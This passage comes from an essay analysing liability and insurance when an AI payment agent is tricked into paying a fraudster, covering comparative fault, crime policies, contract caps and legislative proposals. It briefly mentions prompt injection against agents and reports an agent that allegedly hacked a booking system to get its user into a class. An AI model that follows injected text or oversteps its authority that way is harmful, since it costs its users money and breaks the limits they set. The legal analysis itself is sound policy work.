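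The Indiana Supreme Court's *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) shows how little a crime victim can recover under several liability. James Santelli was robbed and murdered in his motel room. The motel's owner had hired the murderer about a month earlier without checking his criminal record, given him a master keycard, and not taken it back when he walked off the job. The jury set damages at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli. The owner therefore owed $41,400.

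Santelli's estate asked the court to adopt section 14 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Under section 14, someone liable for failing to protect another person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as their own. Under that rule, the motel's owner would have owed 99% of the damages, or about $2.05 million.

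The main argument for section 14 is that a duty to guard against criminals is worth little if a criminal's guilt removes most of the damages for breaching it. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) gives the example of a doctor who carelessly treats a patient with a gunshot wound and contributes to $100,000 of harm. If a careless hunter fired the shot, a jury might assign the doctor half the fault, so the doctor would owe $50,000. If a relative fired it in a planned murder, the doctor's share might fall to 10%, or $10,000, for the same carelessness.

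The Indiana court rejected section 14 because the state's legislature had required juries to compare intentional and careless conduct and had abolished joint and several liability in most cases. In return, the legislature had allowed claimants to recover something even when they were partly at fault. But the court upheld the trial judge's order for a new trial on the percentages, because the evidence did not support assigning the owner only 2% of the fault. It added that a jury may assign more fault to a careless property owner than to the criminal if the owner's conduct contributed more to the harm. A distributor in such a state should therefore emphasise how easily the vendor could have stopped the payment, because comparing moral blame will always favour the vendor.

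Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota treat a criminal's share much as Indiana does. Courts in Florida and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by blaming a crime they should have guarded against.

Stolen money may fall outside section 14 even in a state that accepts the rule. Bublick notes that the Restatement makes an exception for many claims over purely economic loss, including negligence claims, because these may call for different rules. The distributor would first need a valid claim against the vendor or the developer, and would then have to persuade a court to apply section 14 by analogy.

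### The running example in figures

No court has assigned percentages of fault for a deceived AI agent, so the shares used here are illustrative. Yao suggests that a user's share might rise if they knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make payments, particularly after a specific warning. A vendor's or developer's share might rise if the product had no spending cap or did not ask for confirmation before a large payment. If the company responsible for keeping logs cannot produce them, Yao would let the court infer that the logs contained something unfavourable to the company.

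The insurance payout depends on which cover the theft fits, not on percentages of fault. Suppose the policy has a $25,000 retention. If the theft fits the policy's wording for computer fraud, which has a $1 million limit, the insurer pays the $420,000 loss less the retention, or $395,000. If it fits only the social engineering cover, the $100,000 sublimit applies and the distributor bears the other $320,000. If it fits neither, the distributor bears the whole loss unless it can recover from someone else.

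Suppose the claim is uninsured and a court leaves the fraudster out when dividing fault, assigning 60% to the distributor, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the developer. The distributor then bears $252,000, the vendor $126,000 and the developer $42,000. Where majority fault bars recovery, the distributor bears all $420,000. Where recovery is allowed but the vendor has no money, the distributor can collect $168,000 from the developer under joint and several liability. Under several liability, it can collect only the developer's $42,000 and bears $378,000.

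Now suppose the jury must include the fraudster and assigns them half the fault. If the three companies' shares keep the same proportions, the distributor has 30%, the vendor 15% and the developer 5%. Under several liability, the distributor bears the fraudster's $210,000 share as well as its own $126,000. Under section 14, it bears only the $126,000, provided the companies it sues can pay.

The table gives the result for each case. The last row assumes that the distributor's contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees and the fees were $3,000 a month.

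| Case | Distributor bears | Others pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million computer fraud cover | $25,000 | Insurer $395,000 |
| $100,000 social engineering sublimit | $320,000 | Insurer $100,000 |
| No insurance and no successful claim | $420,000 | Nothing |
| Fault of 60%, 30% and 10%, with no bar | $252,000 | Vendor $126,000, developer $42,000 |
| The same fault, with a majority-fault bar | $420,000 | Nothing |
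| Fraudster 50% at fault, several liability | $336,000 | Vendor $63,000, developer $21,000 |
| Fraudster 50% at fault, section 14 | $126,000 | Vendor and developer $294,000 between them |
| $36,000 vendor cap, developer not liable | $384,000 | Vendor $36,000 |

The section 14 result looks too generous to this distributor. The vendor, with 15% of the fault, could owe 65% of the loss, made up of its own $63,000 share and the fraudster's $210,000 share. That may be fair when the claimant did almost nothing wrong, as in *Santelli*, but it is much harder to justify when the claimant was twice as careless as the vendor in guarding against the same fraudster.

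Reallocating the uncollectable share would be a better compromise here. Some states do this, though their methods vary. If a court divided the fraudster's $210,000 among the three companies in proportion to their own fault, the distributor would bear 60%, or $126,000. Its total would be $252,000, the same as when the court leaves the fraudster out.

Including the fraudster when dividing fault can also help a careless distributor. For losses from the start of 2026, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) bars recovery by anyone with 51% or more of the fault. It also requires courts to assign fault to everyone who contributed, even if they are insolvent or unidentified. A distributor whose share falls from 60% to 30% once the fraudster is included can therefore recover $84,000 instead of nothing. Including the fraudster doesn't help in every state. Hawaii compares the claimant's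 fault with the defendants' combined fault, so the distributor's 30% could still exceed the 20% shared by the vendor and the developer.

### Who is repaid first

An insurer that pays the distributor and then sues the vendor and the developer through subrogation has no better claim than the distributor had. If the distributor's own fault or a contractual cap would have limited its award, the same limit applies to the insurer. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer compiled their chart to help insurers judge whether a claim is worth pursuing when the insured was partly at fault.

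Suppose the insurer has paid $395,000 and then recovers a combined $168,000 from the vendor and developer, ignoring legal costs. Many crime policies specify how such money is divided, commonly by covering any loss above the policy limit first, then repaying the insurer, and finally reimbursing the policyholder's retention. Because this loss did not exceed the $1 million limit, the insurer keeps the full $168,000 and the distributor does not recover its $25,000 retention.

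Some courts apply a "made whole" rule, under which the insurer receives nothing until the policyholder has recovered its entire loss. Under that rule, the distributor would take the first $25,000 and the insurer the remaining $143,000. Many of those courts let a clear policy term override the rule, and some do not apply it to retentions.

The order matters much more under the $100,000 sublimit. The insurer has paid $100,000, and $295,000 of the loss lies above the limit. Under the common clause, the distributor receives the whole $168,000 recovery, which reduces its loss from $320,000 to $152,000. If the insurer were repaid first, it would recover its $100,000 and the distributor would receive only $68,000. The distributor would then bear $252,000, the same as without insurance.

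The distributor can also lose insurance money by settling with the vendor too soon. Policies commonly forbid the policyholder from giving up claims after a loss, because the insurer may want to pursue them. If the distributor accepts $10,000 from the vendor and releases the vendor from all other liability, the insurer may refuse to pay some or all of the claim. Many policies do allow the policyholder to waive the insurer's subrogation rights before a loss, and some vendors' contracts require customers to do so.

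### Which fact changes the result most

The distributor's loss depends most on whether its computer fraud cover applies. That cover reduces the loss from $420,000 to $25,000, without a dispute over anyone's share of the fault. If the distributor has both kinds of cover, being paid under the computer fraud cover instead of the social engineering cover saves it $295,000. Shifting ten percentage points of fault from the distributor to the vendor saves it only $42,000 in a state with pure comparative fault.

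A much smaller change in fault can matter near a bar to recovery. In Texas or Illinois, a distributor with 50% of the fault could recover $210,000, but with 51% it would recover nothing. One extra fact, such as an ignored email from the vendor warning about false invoices, could make that difference.

For an uninsured distributor that stays below the bar, the rule on the fraudster's share also makes a $210,000 difference. But neither that rule nor the percentages matter much if the distributor has agreed to the $36,000 cap and has no claim against the developer. It then bears $384,000 whether the jury assigns the vendor 15% of the fault or 90%.

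## Gaps that each party could exploit, and proposals to close them

A vendor that caps its liability at $36,000 has avoided liability for most of the distributor's loss before any fraud occurs. Other parties can also arrange their affairs beforehand, or choose their arguments afterwards, so that someone else pays. Some parties already do this, but other gaps are only predictions, based on comparing rules that different people wrote for different purposes. Even an unplanned gap can cause harm through moral hazard, because a party that expects someone else to pay has less reason to prevent the fraud.

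### Developers and vendors

The clearest gap is that companies can limit their liability by contract, which they do openly, usually by capping it at about a year's fees. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says developers "routinely" shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test the AI model.

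Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers like the distributor, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $420,000. On average, ten of them would lose a total of $4.2 million a year. With the cap, the vendor would owe at most $360,000 of that, even if it lost every case. A payee check that cost $500,000 a year and stopped nearly all the thefts would save far more than it cost, but the vendor would lose money by adding it unless customers paid extra, which they might do if they could tell a good check from a bad one. The main legal obstacles to enforcing the cap are the UK's reasonableness test for standard terms and the American exceptions for fraud and deliberate harm.

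A vendor could also advertise an agent that pays bills unattended while its contract makes the customer responsible for reviewing what the agent does. Contract law generally allows this, and both the advertising and the contract term are already common, but no court appears to have considered the combination in a case about a deceived agent. The distributor could argue that the advertisement was a binding promise, though many contracts exclude promises made outside the written terms. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses the problem more directly, because a control that is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions" would not save a model from being defective. A review screen is little use if the agent pays within a minute.

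Developers may call each new attack unforeseeable, though this is only a prediction. California's AB 316 leaves that defence open, but the defence is weak against an attack as well documented as prompt injection. A less obvious danger is that developers may publish fewer test results, because published results help claimants prove that a developer knew of a weakness. The model bill would require developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and would let a court draw an unfavourable inference if they were missing.

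### Deployers

A distributor might let software make its payments to avoid the "natural person" exclusion, or a low limit that applies only when a fraudster misleads "a person". Under a policy worded like Blue Compass's, this could raise the distributor's payout from $100,000 to $370,000. If the annual chance of such a theft is 1%, the extra $270,000 is worth about $2,700 a year. An agent saves much more than that in wages, so hardly anyone would automate payments for this reason, though it could influence a company deciding whether to keep a human approver.

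No reported claim shows a business doing this, and insurers can rewrite the clause at the next renewal. A business that used the same tactic could also lose its cover if its policy applies only when "your employee" is misled.

A deployer might instead keep a human approver in name only. If a policy or a vendor's contract requires human approval without saying what the person must check, a manager who taps "approve" 300 times a day may satisfy the requirement. Some approvers undoubtedly check very little, but the idea that companies would appoint them to improve their legal position is a guess.

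The tactic is also risky. Logs could show the manager approving forty payments in two minutes, and courts do not always accept nominal review. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the cases Yao discusses, the court found that lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers when they filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The "natural person" exclusion may also apply again if a person approves the payments.

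### Banks and insurers

Banks are already using contracts to make customers bear the losses from agents' mistakes, though federal law limits this for consumers. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 7, 2026), regulators are reportedly examining whether lenders are unfairly trying to hold customers liable.

An insurer could contest two claims for the same loss by describing the agent differently in each. Suppose the distributor claims under its funds transfer cover, which requires a payment made without its knowledge or consent, and under its computer fraud cover, which requires a direct loss. The insurer could answer the first claim by calling the agent the distributor's tool, which would make the agent's payment order the distributor's own act. It could answer the second by saying that the agent weighed the invoice and decided to pay,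 which broke the chain of causation. Leung and colleagues identify a similar uncertainty in policies that do not mention AI, where an insurer may treat the AI as the cause of a loss, the tool that produced it, a product that failed or part of the background.

An insurer could argue both that a deceived agent's act was the distributor's own and that the act broke the chain of causation. American procedure lets parties argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, and these two do not always conflict, because the law can treat an act as the distributor's for one purpose and as a break in causation for another. But courts usually read unclear policy wording against the insurer, and in many states they award extra damages if an insurer refuses a claim without a reasonable basis. The insurer can usually defend itself against those damages by showing that the law was unsettled. There is no reported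 claim yet in which an insurer has made both arguments about a deceived agent.

Insurers can also remove the ambiguity by withdrawing cover, and some have done so. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved from policies with no wording on AI to policies with either express cover or absolute exclusions.

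### Attackers

A careful business concentrates its checks on large payments, because checking every small one would cost more than it saved. A fraudster can therefore steal a little from each of many victims, and insurance often doesn't help because each loss may be smaller than the retention. The fake software site that asked coding agents for $3 fits this pattern, although its owners may have had other reasons for choosing a low price. RUSI describes another fraud that relied on ordinary purchases. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its standalone website, criminals set up copies, and in June 2026 a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers.

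A limit on each payment does little against this method. A limit on total payments to new recipients works better, as does checking the payee on payments of any size. Banks and vendors may also notice a pattern across many customers that no single victim could see.

It is less plausible that fraudsters rely on disputes between victims and insurers. Those disputes can take years, but the money has usually gone long before lawyers get involved, and a bank can try to recall it before anyone knows who will bear the loss. A dispute could do more harm by keeping evidence private. If the distributor's lawyers advise it not to share the deceptive invoice with the vendor, the same text may deceive the vendor's other customers. This too is a prediction, and a contract could address the risk by requiring the distributor to report such invoices promptly and preventing the vendor from treating the reports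 as admissions.

### Making the deployer pay by default

Leaving the loss with the deployer unless it can prove that someone else is liable would mostly preserve the current position. Banks support this approach in their terms. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which AI developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. A developer could argue that a fraudster who plants text for an agent to read is such a third party. Hyperdimensional quotes a more general reason for holding the user responsible from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who says that even the most powerful AI works under authority delegated by a human, and that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

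The rule gives deployers a strong incentive to take precautions that only they can take. The distributor sets the payment limit and knows which accounts its suppliers use. But it cannot see or change the agent's design, and a vendor that owes almost nothing has little reason to improve it. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. This proposal would protect a distributor that had told its agent to pay only accounts on file, but perhaps not one that had simply told it to pay suppliers.

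Supporters of the default can reply that deployers are free to buy a safer agent or negotiate a better contract, but small companies usually have to accept standard terms. A legislature could keep the default but make a vendor's liability cap unenforceable when the vendor had left out an inexpensive payee check. That would give the vendor a reason to build the check while still leaving the distributor a reason to set a sensible limit.

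### Strict liability for developers

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute is whether AI companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Serious proposals for strict liability usually take a middle position, in which the developer pays even if nobody proves it was careless, but only if its product was defective.

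The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in 2025, takes this position. It counts financial injury as harm, so the economic loss rule would not bar claims under the Act. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so both the agent vendor and the company that made the model would qualify.

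However, the distributor could not bring its own claim, because only individuals and attorneys general could sue, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. If the stolen money was a private customer's deposit, the customer could sue. The court would then have to dismiss the distributor from that case on request if the developer was also a defendant and could pay, and if the distributor had neither substantially modified the agent nor intentionally misused it. Setting a $500,000 limit with no checks is careless, but it probably isn't intentional misuse.

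The ban on contract terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability might help the distributor more. It also covers liability under state law, so the distributor could use it to challenge the $36,000 cap in an ordinary contract claim. Courts would have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees was unreasonable.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make the developer, distributor and deployer of a defective advanced AI model jointly and severally liable, each to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause. A court deciding whether the model was defective would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against prompt injection. But the bill does not define harm to include financial loss and otherwise keeps each state's existing product liability law, so claims for stolen money could still fail under the economic loss rule.

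Strict liability encourages developers to find precautions that a claimant could never have identified. Its main drawback is that deployers have little reason to check new bank details if the developer always pays. The usual reply is to reduce a careless deployer's award, so that the developer covers a deployer's loss in full only if the deployer was careful. This preserves both parties' incentives to take care if courts can tell what a careful deployer would have done. The AI LEAD Act's dismissal rule weakens this balance, but a customer might still sue the distributor for negligence under state law because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

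Several American proposals from late 2026 mainly concern agents that attack outsiders. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Such a law might apply to an Australian case that Axios mentions, in which an agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class. It would not help the distributor, because the distributor's agent did not hack anyone.

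Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act could be more relevant because it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The customer who lost a deposit is a third party, so the Act could help if it covers financial loss. The distributor might not qualify as a third party because it is the vendor's customer.

### Compulsory insurance

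In October 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, but the EU never adopted the rule. Requiring agent vendors to carry this insurance would ensure that a successful claimant could collect its award. It could also make vendors more careful, because an insurer can refuse to cover an agent without a payee check or charge more to cover it. Leung and colleagues cite research showing that cyber insurers already act as informal regulators by turning disputed risks into conditions for cover.

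Requiring vendors to carry insurance would help claimants only if another rule let them recover their losses from vendors, because the requirement would not itself make vendors liable. If the economic loss rule bars the distributor's negligence claim, the vendor's insurer owes nothing, and if a contract caps the award at $36,000, the insurer pays no more than that.

Insurers may also be unwilling to provide the cover, because they depend on losses being independent. The vendor with 1,000 customers can expect about ten thefts a year if fraudsters find victims one by one. If the same text deceives every copy of the vendor's agent, a single campaign could cost $420 million. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb one very large loss but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that an AI provider's mistake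 had spread across many customers.

A government could cover losses above a certain level, as the United States does for nuclear power. But a public guarantee would create its own moral hazard if vendors paid nothing for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation also considers no-fault compensation schemes for harm from agents. Such a fund could pay victims without a lawsuit, and charging vendors according to their safeguards would preserve some incentive to prevent harm.

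Leung and colleagues think some agents need better controls before anyone insures them, including those with the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A payment agent that reads strangers' invoices usually has all three. If insurers demanded controls that small vendors could not afford, compulsory insurance would leave the market to large companies.

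### Reimbursement for deceived agents

A short amendment to British law could close one gap. The rules on authorised push payment fraud protect "a consumer" whom a fraudster deceives. If they also covered software acting with the consumer's authority, an agent's payment would no longer fall outside both routes to a refund.

HM Treasury's July consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, which closed on October 6, 2026, asked about part of this problem. Its question about agents mentioned liability for unauthorised payments, but not reimbursement for payments that a customer authorised because of fraud. Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026) notes that the government acknowledged the present framework was not designed with autonomous AI in mind.

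The Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review, published in July, recommended frameworks for trusted agents that cover consent, identity, control and liability, according to PwC. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the regulator announced plans in October for such a framework, which will also cover delegated authority and how agents carry out transactions. None of this is yet a rule that a victim could use to claim a refund.

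Extending reimbursement would encourage banks to look for suspicious payments by agents. Receiving banks, which share the cost under the rules, would also have a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. But customers might become less careful, an objection the payments industry raised before the British scheme began. According to FF News, the Payments Association asked for a cap of £30,000 per claim instead of the proposed £415,000, and for incentives for consumers to be cautious. The eventual cap was £85,000.

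Lowering the refund is a clumsy solution. In the earlier calculation, calling suppliers about new bank details cost the distributor $3,000 a year and prevented an expected loss of $4,200. With a full refund, the distributor saves $3,000 by not calling, and the banks bear the expected loss of $4,200. With a partial refund, calling saves the distributor money only if it still bears more than about 71% of any loss ($3,000 divided by $4,200). The refund would therefore have to be below about 29%, which would give victims little protection.

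A full refund given only if the distributor makes the calls works better. The distributor then pays $3,000 for the calls instead of risking the uninsured loss, and recovers its money if a fraudster still succeeds. British law already denies reimbursement to grossly negligent customers, but that standard is vague. A rule for agents could instead require a specific precaution, such as an automatic check against verified accounts. It should also let banks recover some of the cost from a vendor whose agent lacked the check, because otherwise the vendor would pay nothing.

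### Treating a deceived agent like a deceived employee

Insurers and their customers could settle many disputes without waiting for legislation. A crime policy might state that, for social engineering cover, "employee" includes software the insured has authorised to make payments. Brokers and buyers have the clearest interest in such a clause. Rosanes reports that the specialist insurer CFC has already added express AI wording to its technology, professional liability and cyber policies, but the distributor would mainly rely on a crime policy.

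Older disputes about "silent" cyber cover offer a useful precedent. Leung and colleagues describe how the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused losses that property policies neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded. Lloyd's of London then required insurers to state, by 2020, whether certain property policies covered cyber losses. With a similar requirement for AI agents, buyers would at least know what they had bought, but many insurers might comply by excluding the risk.

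Equal treatment would help a company whose policy would otherwise pay nothing, but it might hurt one with broad computer fraud cover. In the running example, it would guarantee the distributor $100,000 under the social engineering limit but weaken the argument that deceiving software is ordinary computer fraud, for which the distributor could recover $395,000. Insurance would also matter less when companies choose between a clerk and an agent.

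An insurer could fairly object to treating an agent as an employee, because a deceived clerk might pay three false invoices while an agent could repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A single limit for all losses from one deception would contain that risk. The policy could also accept an automated payee check in place of a telephone call by an employee. It should count agents as employees only for losses from deception. Crime policies also cover theft by employees, so a wider definition could start a new dispute over whether a faulty agent had stolen the money.

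### Letting courts adapt existing law

Some people think courts can deal with these losses without new legislation. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks want developers to be financially responsible for safety and consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Similarly, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to transactions by AI agents, according to The Payments Association.

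Hyperdimensional points out that judges, juries and scholars built most of American strict product liability without a legislative vote, and could extend it to software in the same way. The essay regards this possibility as a risk to developers, but claimants might see it as an opportunity.

Yao gives the most detailed account of how courts could adapt. An employer is usually liable for an employee who does a job badly, but not for one who goes off on private business (a "frolic"). Yao would have courts use an agent's logs to find where it departed from the task its user had authorised. Developers would have to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which includes checking actions against the user's constraints, confirming important steps and keeping adequate logs. An agent that sent $480,000 to a new account without asking anyone would probably fail that standard.

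The approach suits an agent that departs from its task better than one that a fraudster has deceived. The distributor's log may show no obvious departure, because the agent was told to pay a supplier's invoice and apparently did so.

Relying on courts is also slow, and companies can settle the cases most likely to set a precedent, as happened in *Garcia*. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Eastland, says it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Courts also have less freedom where a statute already answers the question. A judge can decide that a deceived agent did not break the chain of causation, but cannot easily ignore the Article 4A rule that a receiving bank is liable for a mismatched name only if it actually knew of the mismatch.

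Congress could also change the law that courts are adapting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill by September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law could help the distributor prove that the vendor owed it a duty, and could displace state statutes such as AB 316.
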